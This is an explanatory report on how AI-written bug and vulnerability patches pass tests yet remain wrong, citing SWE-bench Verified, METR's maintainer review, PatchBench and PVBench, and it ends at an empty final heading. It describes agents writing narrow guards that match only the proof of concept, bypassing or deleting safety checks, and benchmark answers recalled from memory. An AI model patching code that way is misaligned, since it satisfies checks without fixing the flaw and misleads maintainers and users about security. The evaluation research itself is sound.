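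Companies that fix their own code have moved faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says open-source fixes are slower largely because they usually depend on volunteers, who have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. At Google, checking a security report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. An automated system now removes duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw and sends it to the right developer, which Google estimates saves hundreds of hours a month. Models also propose fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities and write tests for them before a developer reviews the result.

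Many of OSS Scanner's 45 reports on curl came with a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but a maintainer usually still had to analyse the problem and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

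## Judging a repair that passes its tests

Running the project's tests is the quickest way to check a suggested patch, but an overfitted patch can pass them all and still be wrong. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

### How a wrong patch passes

Suppose the weather station's software has a function that decides whether a year is a leap year:

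```c
int is_leap_year(int year) {
    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The function accepts every year that is divisible by 4. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was one and 1900 wasn't. The project has tests for 2023, 2024 and 1900, and the function fails the last of these. A repair tool then adds one line:

```c
int is_leap_year(int year) {
    if (year == 1900) return 0;
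    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

All three tests now pass, but the function still returns the wrong answer for 2100. A different patch might reject every century year, with `year % 4 == 0 && year % 100 != 0`. It also passes the three tests and handles 2100 correctly, but it gets 2000 wrong, which the original function got right. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) calls the first problem incomplete fixing and the second regression introduction, and a single patch can have both.

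Tests for 2000 and 2100 would expose these two patches, but many other wrong functions would still pass. A function that answers yes or no for each of the 201 years from 1900 to 2100 can behave in 2²⁰¹ different ways. Three tests determine three of those answers, which leaves 2¹⁹⁸ possibilities (about 4 followed by 59 zeros), only one of them correct. No programmer would write most of these, but a tool guided only by test results can't tell them apart. Someone could test all 201 years here, but a function that accepts text of any length has infinitely many possible inputs.

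Al-Bataineh (2026) argues in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* that better engineering can't eliminate overfitting. Whether a program always behaves as intended is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. Without a full specification, tests also describe only part of the intended behaviour. Undecidability applies to programs in general, and it doesn't rule out proving that a particular patch is correct or making overfitting rarer with better tests.

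### Repair tools before language models

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two early repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. GenProg makes random edits by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, then combines the versions that pass the most tests. TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits. Researchers had usually judged such tools by the same tests the tools used to build their patches.

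Smith and colleagues instead used 998 faulty student versions of six small C programs from an introductory course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and software generated most of the other to cover every branch of a model solution. The repair tool used one suite to produce a patch, and the researchers judged the patch on the other.

The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite didn't test. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, and the instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated tests did.

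Novice programmers overfit too. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, but not the tests themselves, and their own fixes often failed the other suite. Neither tool overfitted significantly less than the students did. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

Language models have information that GenProg lacked. A model given a bug report about 1900 has probably learned the rule for leap years and can apply it to 2100. This should make overfitting less common, but it still happens.

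### Issues that only look solved

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that developers screened for quality. An agent receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. Its patch must pass hidden tests, including at least one that failed before the fix. Where possible, other tests check that existing features still work.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined passing patches from three tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

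They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. Some differences may be acceptable, because an issue can leave behaviour unspecified. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these patches inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The true share could be higher, since the generated tests may have missed some differences.

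One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, SymPy raised an error when creating an ordinary point because a check wrongly identified the coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developers corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped it in that mode, which removed the reported error but also allowed coordinates that really were imaginary.

### Adding a guard instead of deleting code

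Language models often add a condition around faulty code that the developers removed. Suppose the weather station converts temperatures to Fahrenheit twice. A developer would delete the second conversion, but a model might keep it and add a condition that skips it in the situation the bug report describes.

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified patches from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of 1,703 passing patches, 29.0% kept logic that the developers had removed in their own fix and added code to bypass it. Most often, a new condition handled the reported case and the old code still ran for every other input.

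The researchers then chose 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the developers' fix, and added a check that a particular piece of code was gone. They gave these tasks to four newer models:

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also removed the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
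| All four | 63.2% | 41.9% |

The lower figures don't measure how often repairs are correct, because the added check looks for the old code in the source file, not for wrong behaviour. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a patch that keeps the old code may be a valid alternative. But if the old code stays, the next person to work on the program has to figure out whether both code paths are necessary.

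In a second test, the models only had to remove something from a file. The researchers chose difficult deletions, each involving at least three separate places in the file. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79% of the 200 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74%. When the researchers also supplied the exact lines to delete, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 97.7% of the 173 tasks it attempted, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5%. It now tended to delete too much or add something new.

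The habit may come partly from training. When the team made deletion examples 0.7% of the data in one stage of a small model's training, its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 25.4% to 30.7%.

### Repairing the same code again and again

A newly reported bug rarely comes with a test, so some repair systems have the model write one from the bug report. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable such tests are, using two models that are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed its own tests in 229 of 449 tasks, but 50 of those 229 patches (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. Of the 176 GPT-4o patches that passed its own tests, 58 (33.0%) failed the hidden ones.

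Further attempts helped little. In the 220 tasks where Claude's patch had failed its own test, the system revised the patch or the test up to 15 times. After this, 22 more patches passed their own tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had already been correct before revision, and two other correct patches became wrong, so the net gain was five solved tasks. Hiding the test from the model and telling it only whether the patch had passed did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers gave Claude the official tests for the issue, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them (5.8%) broke something that older tests covered.

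A model that repairs code without tests has to decide for itself when to stop. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in C++ solutions to 20 contest problems. The models saw only the current code, not test results or a record of earlier changes.

In one set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit per round to programs that were correct at the start. It broke a correct program in 21.6% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 2.0%. If these rates stayed constant, the programs would approach a balance in which breakages equal repairs:

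share correct = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate)

This gives 2.0 ÷ 23.6, or about 8%, even though every program was correct to begin with. The real rates vary between programs, so this is only a rough guide.

Rewriting the whole file in each round did less damage. When the programs started out faulty and Gemini always chose its most likely output, it repaired 10.1% of faulty versions per round and broke 7.3% of correct ones. Sometimes a model made and undid the same changes indefinitely, in some cases alternating between a correct program and a faulty one.

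In the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found an internal signal that tracked whether the model considered the code buggy. Weakening this signal stopped all editing, so the correct programs stayed intact but none of the faulty ones were repaired.

Larger models may do less damage, and an agent that can run the code has better grounds for deciding when to stop. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models made several attempts to repair programs that had failed when run. All four models tested on 50 recent contest problems improved, by 2 to 16 percentage points. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that two rounds of security repair, with tests after each, fixed more flaws than one round and rarely broke other features. Most of the remaining failures came from editing the wrong part of the code.

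### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer may also reject a patch that does everything the issue asks. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

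METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

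This doesn't mean that half of the patches malfunctioned. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

METR charts the reasons for rejection without giving exact counts. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially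 weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, and newer models might do better. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

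Poor code quality causes practical problems even if the program works. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had four leading models make a second change to a project after either an agent or a person had made the first. The models more often did worse when building on the agent's code, though the size of the effect varied by model and task. The study didn't test whether human developers have the same difficulty.

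*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that real projects merge 84.3% of pull requests written by Claude, 73.5% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those by Devin. These rates aren't directly comparable with METR's, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for revisions.

A merge doesn't prove that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents had written to make code run faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower on its main workload, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. Most of the patches' tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had improved anything.

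### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also make a repair system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks.

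In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Models often repaired the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

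The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, though there may be more faulty tasks among those OpenAI didn't audit. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

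METR found fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random. The two findings are also compatible, since a task can have an unfair test and still receive mostly bad patches.

Unfair tests also make overfitting harder to measure. Ahmed and colleagues counted a patch as overfitted if it passed the model's test but failed a hidden one. If the hidden test required a function name that was never mentioned, the patch may have been correct.

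OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from a later version of the software. A rising score could therefore reflect better memory of the answers.

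OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some tests reject correct patches, while others accept incomplete ones. In 9.4% of all tasks, engineers most often chose accepting incomplete patches as the main fault, but a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. The two errors push a score in opposite directions, so correcting only one could make the score less accurate.

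### Detecting overfitted patches automatically

Wang and colleagues could look for suspicious patches by comparing them with the developers' fixes. No such fix exists for a new bug, so researchers have built tools to detect overfitted patches without one. Some check the code for suspicious patterns, some run extra tests, and others are trained on past patches that people have labelled correct or incorrect.

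*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these detectors on patches for Java bugs. One set had 819 patches from ten older repair tools, and the other had 170 from RepairLLaMA, a repair system based on a language model. All the patches passed their tests, but people had judged only 16% of the first set and 37% of the second to be correct.

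Accuracy alone is as misleading here as it is for reviewers, because a detector that rejected every patch in the first set would be right 84% of the time. This table shows the results for the two detectors with the clearest strengths, LLM4PatchCorrect, which asks a language model, and Invalidator, which runs extra tests:

| Detector | Patches from | Correct patches kept | Overfitted patches rejected | Share of kept patches that were correct |
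|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Older tools | 45% | 87% | 40% |
| Invalidator | Older tools | 92% | 35% | 21% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 77% | 49% |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 12% | 38% |

LLM4PatchCorrect removed most of the incorrect patches but also more than half of the correct ones. Invalidator kept nearly all the correct patches, but it rejected so few of RepairLLaMA's incorrect ones that the share of correct patches rose only from 37% to 38%.

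Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with a developer who reads the patches in random order until finding a correct one. Random order did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. Random order is hard to beat because there are usually few patches to read. If a bug has five patches and two are correct, a developer who reads two at random has a 70% chance of seeing a correct one (1 − 3/5 × 2/4). A detector that discards both correct patches reduces that chance to zero.

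*Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025) found the same weakness in three other detectors. TBar, an older repair tool, ranked a correct patch first for 29 bugs. Filtering its patches with a detector reduced that number to 25, 22 or 13, depending on the detector.

Their own detector, Prism, raised the number to 32. It analyses how a patch changes the program's possible behaviour, for example whether a function that used to return different values now always returns the same one. It is also trained to prioritise keeping correct patches. Across ten repair tools, filtering with Prism produced nine more correct first-ranked patches and cut the number of first-ranked patches to review by 12%. The number of correct ones can rise because removing a bad patch from the top of the list may move a good one up.

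These gains are modest, and Williams and colleagues did not include Prism in their comparison. They also did not test a current coding agent as a detector. Such an agent could read the whole project and run the patched program, and might do better than the six tools they tested.

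## Checking that a security patch removes the flaw

A patch that handles nearly every case may be good enough for an ordinary bug but not for a vulnerability, because an attacker can search for the cases it missed. AI systems' measured success at repairing vulnerabilities depends heavily on whether researchers search for those cases too. In a September 2026 test, one agent's repairs of 213 flaws scored 97% on the simplest check and 59% on the full set of checks.

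### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Running the PoC again is the simplest check, and both bad patches for the weather station pass it. One patch rejects only an hour of −3, and the other rejects hour 0 along with every negative hour.

A stricter check tries related inputs, such as −4 and −1,000, which a fuzzer can generate by varying the PoC. These inputs expose the patch written only for −3. To catch the lost midnight reading, a tester can run the program on ordinary inputs, the hours 0 to 23, and compare its output with that of a correctly repaired version.

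None of this establishes what the program should do when the hour is −3. When developers fix a flaw themselves, they often record the intended behavior in a new test. If they want the function to return "no reading", a patch that instead shuts down the whole program would fail their test, even though it blocks the attack and doesn't change how the program handles ordinary hours.

Finally, an expert can read the patch and judge whether it removes the cause of the flaw. The expert may notice a mistake that none of the test inputs triggered.

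The order is only a rough guide. Developers' tests usually cover a few inputs, so they can miss mistakes that a comparison over thousands of inputs would catch.

### A crash far from its cause

The weather station's program fails on the line that contains the mistake, but a larger program can fail far from the mistake that caused the failure. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then runs.

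When a function call has up to 14 arguments, mruby's compiler gives each one its own slot. When there are 15 or more, it packs them all into an array in a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which layout to read.

In one kind of assignment, two extra values take up slots, so the compiler should pack the ordinary arguments into an array once there are 13 of them. One line of the compiler used 14 instead. With 13 arguments, the compiler therefore left them unpacked, but the virtual machine counted 15 values and treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler.

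The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array before reading it. This stopped the proof of concept, but other parts of the virtual machine read arguments the same way, and a similar assignment still made the program read the wrong memory. The patch also failed if the first argument was itself an array. The virtual machine then treated that array as the whole list of arguments and continued with the wrong values, without an error message.

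SEC-bench, a set of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities, accepts any patch that stops the proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. But 81% of its patches changed a function in the stack trace, the crash report's list of functions that were running when the program failed. In the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the flaw outside those functions, 64% of the agent's patches still changed one of them. Some of these patches may be valid, since a flaw can have more than one good fix, but the PoC check doesn't show which ones are.

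### Fixes that a model may remember

The flaws in SEC-bench are public, and so are the developers' fixes. To see whether models were reproducing these fixes from memory, Shen and colleagues compared each patch with the developers' own. Their measure combines four scores between 0 and 1:

similarity = 0.3 × wording + 0.3 × wording with extra weight on keywords + 0.2 × code structure + 0.2 × data flow

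The measure ignores comments and the text of error messages, and it distinguishes added lines from removed ones. A similarity above 0.75 counts as a close match. The researchers tested each model twice, once with only the relevant piece of code and once as an agent that could explore the project and run the program:

| Model | Close matches, model alone | Close matches, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
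| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' fixes. The researchers suspect that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix. However, there are only a few natural ways to write a missing bounds check, so a programmer who had never seen the original might write almost the same line. Agents may also match more often because they find the correct fix more often. Three security researchers confirmed that the measure identifies similar patches, but nobody outside the AI companies can check whether a model saw a particular fix in training.

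### How PatchBench works

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. They started with past vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects and kept only those whose fix lay outside the functions in the stack trace. They then undid each fix in the newest version of the project in which doing so still recreated the flaw. Finally, they altered the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables, rewriting loops and moving conditions into new functions, so that the old fix would no longer fit.

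This produced 213 tasks from 32 projects. The share of close matches fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents, so copied fixes can't explain much of their success on PatchBench. The new tasks are also harder, so the fall doesn't prove that the earlier matches came from memory. About 40% of the patches changed entirely different code from the correct fix.

The researchers also checked every official fix by hand and found that some did not remove the cause of the flaw. One fix in the graphics library Skia only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the old proof-of-concept input stopped working but the flaw remained. They discarded such cases and removed unrelated edits from the other fixes, which gave them a correct version of each program to compare with.

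An agent receives the project, the PoC, the crash report, and commands for rebuilding the program and rerunning the PoC. It has no internet access and can spend up to $5 per task. The agent is told to fix the underlying cause, but the supplied commands only check whether the PoC still works.

The researchers ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each to find related inputs. One stayed close to the proof-of-concept input's path through the program and found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for an ordinary fuzzer. The fuzzers also produced harmless inputs. A patched program must process these without sanitizer errors and give the same output as the correct version. It must also pass every project test that the correct version passes.

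### From 207 patches to 117

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 11 agents. The counts below follow from the percentages that Shen and colleagues report:

| Requirement, added to those above | Patches that still pass | Share of 213 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The PoC no longer works | 207 | 97.2% |
| Related inputs no longer work | 174 | 81.7% |
| Ordinary inputs and project tests give the right results | 126 | 59.2% |
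| A manual review finds the cause fully removed | about 117 | about 55% |

Related inputs defeated 33 of the patches that had stopped the proof-of-concept exploit. Another 48 withstood all the known attacks but changed how the program behaved, and the project's own tests would have missed many of these. Without the comparison of outputs, 18 more patches would have passed. The researchers read all 18 and found that every one was wrong, so the comparison was catching real errors, not just harmless differences.

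The manual review found that about nine (7.1%) of the 126 patches that had passed every automatic check still left the cause of the flaw partly in place.

Other agents lost a similar or larger share of their patches:

| Agent and model | Stopped the PoC | Passed all automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 48.4% |
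| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, the average fell from 83.1% to 45.3%. Checking only the PoC can also rank agents incorrectly. It makes GPT-5 look far better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which actually repaired slightly more flaws.

Atlantis and RoboDuck took first and third place in the AI Cyber Challenge, but they did worse here than general-purpose agents that used the same models. Their designs date from a time when models needed more guidance. One part of Atlantis, for example, can change only a single function per patch.

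RoboDuck can end a run when the model isn't confident, which lowers its score but may not make its patches less trustworthy. Of its patches that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC), 64% passed the other automatic checks, compared with 61% for Codex. A maintainer who accepted either agent's patches just because they stopped the PoC would be wrong about equally often.

### How the wrong patches fail

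Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check, and 41 of them added an incomplete safeguard near the crash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, for example, Codex enlarged an array just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values to different arrays further on. The share was similar for Claude Code (47 of 87) and for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72).

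Some patches blocked every known attack but damaged the program because the agent had misunderstood the cause of the flaw. In Assimp, a library for reading 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model.

Other agents stopped the crash by deleting the code that crashed. Buttercup, another system from the AI Cyber Challenge, did this in nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic. It removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Deletion is sometimes a good repair, for example when a program releases the same piece of memory twice and the patch removes the second release.

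When agents made mistakes, they usually wrote conditions that were too narrow and matched only the proof-of-concept exploit. The least common mistake was rejecting valid inputs along with the dangerous ones, as in the weather station that lost its midnight reading.

### Larger budgets and other limits

Shen and colleagues found that raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task helped very little. Codex went from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code gained 1.4 points, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.3. With the higher limit, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of the tasks, so the agents usually stopped on their own. This makes sense if an agent treats a PoC that no longer works as a sign that it has finished. However, all the models used medium reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show what a higher setting would do.

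The 11 agents together left 67 of the tasks, or 31%, unsolved. But PatchBench leaves out flaws whose fix is in code listed in the stack trace, which are probably easier. In SEC-bench, only 92 of 300 flaws had a fix outside that code. An agent that repairs 59% of PatchBench's flaws would therefore probably do better on an ordinary mix of C and C++ vulnerabilities.

PatchBench's strictest automatic check also requires a correct version of the program, which doesn't exist for a newly discovered flaw. A team could compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but this would count against a good patch that deliberately changes some behaviour. Twenty minutes of fuzzing can't reach every path through a program, which is why the nine incomplete patches passed.

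Newer models may do better, but perhaps not by much. In November, GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, compared with 76.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. These scores don't separate patching bugs from finding them.

### Tests that developers added later

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents PVBench, a set of 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. It judges each patch by the test that the project's developers added with their own fix. Three repair systems, each run with GPT-4.1 and then with Claude Sonnet 4, made five attempts at every flaw. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the project's existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new test.

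One flaw was in PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of numbers or letters. The function checked whether both arguments were text by adding the numeric codes for their types. Text has the code 6, so two pieces of text add up to 12. But a decimal number (code 5) and an array (code 7) also add up to 12, so the function could treat them as text and crash.

The developers replaced the sum with a separate check on each argument. An AI patch also stopped the crash, but by raising an error unless both arguments were text. PHP deliberately allows mixing numbers and text. In the developers' test, the range from 9.9 to the text "0" should produce ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but the AI-patched version gives an error message.

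Yu and colleagues classed 680 of the 1,250 failures as violations of the program's specification, like this one. In another 515, the patch changed a different function from the one the developers fixed, which the researchers took as a sign that the patch had missed the cause. The remaining 55 used poor coding practices. One of these, in the compiler toolkit LLVM, used an overflow check that C++ compilers are allowed to remove during optimisation, so the finished software might not contain it.

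The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 28% of them, the systems produced patches that passed the basic checks but none that passed the developers' test. For 31%, every patch that passed the basic checks also passed the developers' test. Running the same system again would therefore often repeat the mistake. The risky vulnerabilities may also be predictable. Patches for null-pointer flaws, in which a program tries to use a memory address that was never set, failed especially often, perhaps because adding a null check is a familiar way to stop the crash.

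The developers' tests may have rejected a few correct patches, as some of SWE-bench Verified's tests did, and they also missed some bad ones. The researchers read all 1,702 patches that passed and found that 172 (10%) got around a safety check instead of fixing the flaw, for example by deleting the check or reserving far more memory than the program needed. If the 1,250 patches that failed were all wrong too, 48% of the patches that passed the basic checks were bad.

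The models in this experiment date from the first half of 2025, so the 42% is weak evidence of how a current agent would perform, but it shows how much the usual combination of a PoC and existing tests can miss.

### Expert review

Team Atlanta, the winner of the AI Cyber Challenge, had experts review every patch in its own experiment. Its *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes how ten combinations of agents and models, all current in February, tried to repair the competition's 63 planted flaws. Each agent had up to three attempts. If a patch failed to compile, failed the project's tests or didn't stop the proof of concept, the agent saw the error before trying again.

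The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest repaired about 36 (57%). In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 33. But about 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, depending on the combination. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

The team found 145 wrong patches, spread over 34 of the flaws. The most common mistake, in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 treated the symptom instead of the cause, and 28 added a safeguard that was too weak. Some agents trusted the wrong data. In a flaw planted in Wireshark, an attacker controlled the number giving a network packet's length, and many agents still used that number when handling memory. In a variant of a well-known flaw in the logging library Log4j, many agents restricted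 a dangerous feature to certain protocols when the safe repair was to disable it completely.

Expert review on this scale is expensive, so the team also tested whether GPT-5.3 Codex could choose the best of several patches that had all passed the automatic checks, with no other guidance. The patches it chose were nearly always at least as good as the best single agent's, and three to choose from were usually enough. This method can't help when all the patches are wrong.

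Asking a model to judge a single patch has worked less well. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *PATCHEVAL* that AI judges often overlooked errors and accepted patches for resembling the developers' fix. The study's use of older models may partly explain this, but a weak patch may also be easier to spot beside a better one.

A mathematical proof can go further than testing because it covers every possible input. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. But a proof guarantees only the property that was proved. For example, a proof that the weather station never reads outside its array would also hold for the version that loses the midnight temperature.

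### Why the scores differ so much

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol has taken three of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | Flaws | Information for the agent | What counts as a repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Past C and C++ flaws | PoC and crash report | The PoC stops working | 97.3% |
| PatchEval-Verified | Past Go, JavaScript and Python flaws | Written description of the flaw | Revised tests find the flaw gone | 83.9% |
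| PatchBench | Altered C and C++ flaws with a cause away from the crash | PoC and crash report | All the automatic checks pass | 59.2% |

Scores are lower on PatchBench than on SEC-bench mostly because PatchBench checks patches more strictly. If PatchBench had checked only whether a patch stops the PoC, Codex would have scored 97.2%, almost the same as on SEC-bench. Nobody has published how many of Codex's SEC-bench patches would pass PatchBench's full set of checks.

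In the original version of PatchEval, from November 2025, the best system repaired only 53 of 230 flaws, or 23%. The researchers later realised that some of their tests, which they had adapted from the projects' own, could be passed only by fixing the flaw in one particular way. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities*, published in July 2026, presents revised tests and reports the 83.9% score. The rise from 23% reflects both better models and fairer tests, and the published scores don't separate the two. The revised tests are also more thorough in some cases, and the researchers warn that even the official fix may fail them.

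*CVE-Bench*, a smaller benchmark with 20 real vulnerabilities, had a similar problem. Its author found in May 2026 that five of the security tests rejected valid repairs. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points.

The same test suggests that models repair flaws more often when they have more information about them. GPT-5.5 repaired 60% of the flaws when it received the full security advisory. Its average was 50% across that condition and two others, in which it learned only how the program misbehaved or only where the flaw was. The test had only 20 flaws, so 60% is 12 repairs and the difference could be chance. Still, a written description like those in PatchEval-Verified may explain the cause of a flaw, whereas a crash report mainly shows where the program failed. PatchEval-Verified also uses public flaws without altering the code, so some models may remember the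 fixes.

Finally, the choice of flaws can raise or lower a score. Team Atlanta describes the competition's flaws as varied rather than deliberately difficult, while PatchBench excludes cases where the stack trace reveals the flaw's location. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), from 1Password, goes further by choosing only six complex vulnerabilities, and it reports a low success rate.

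### Guidance for people who use these patches

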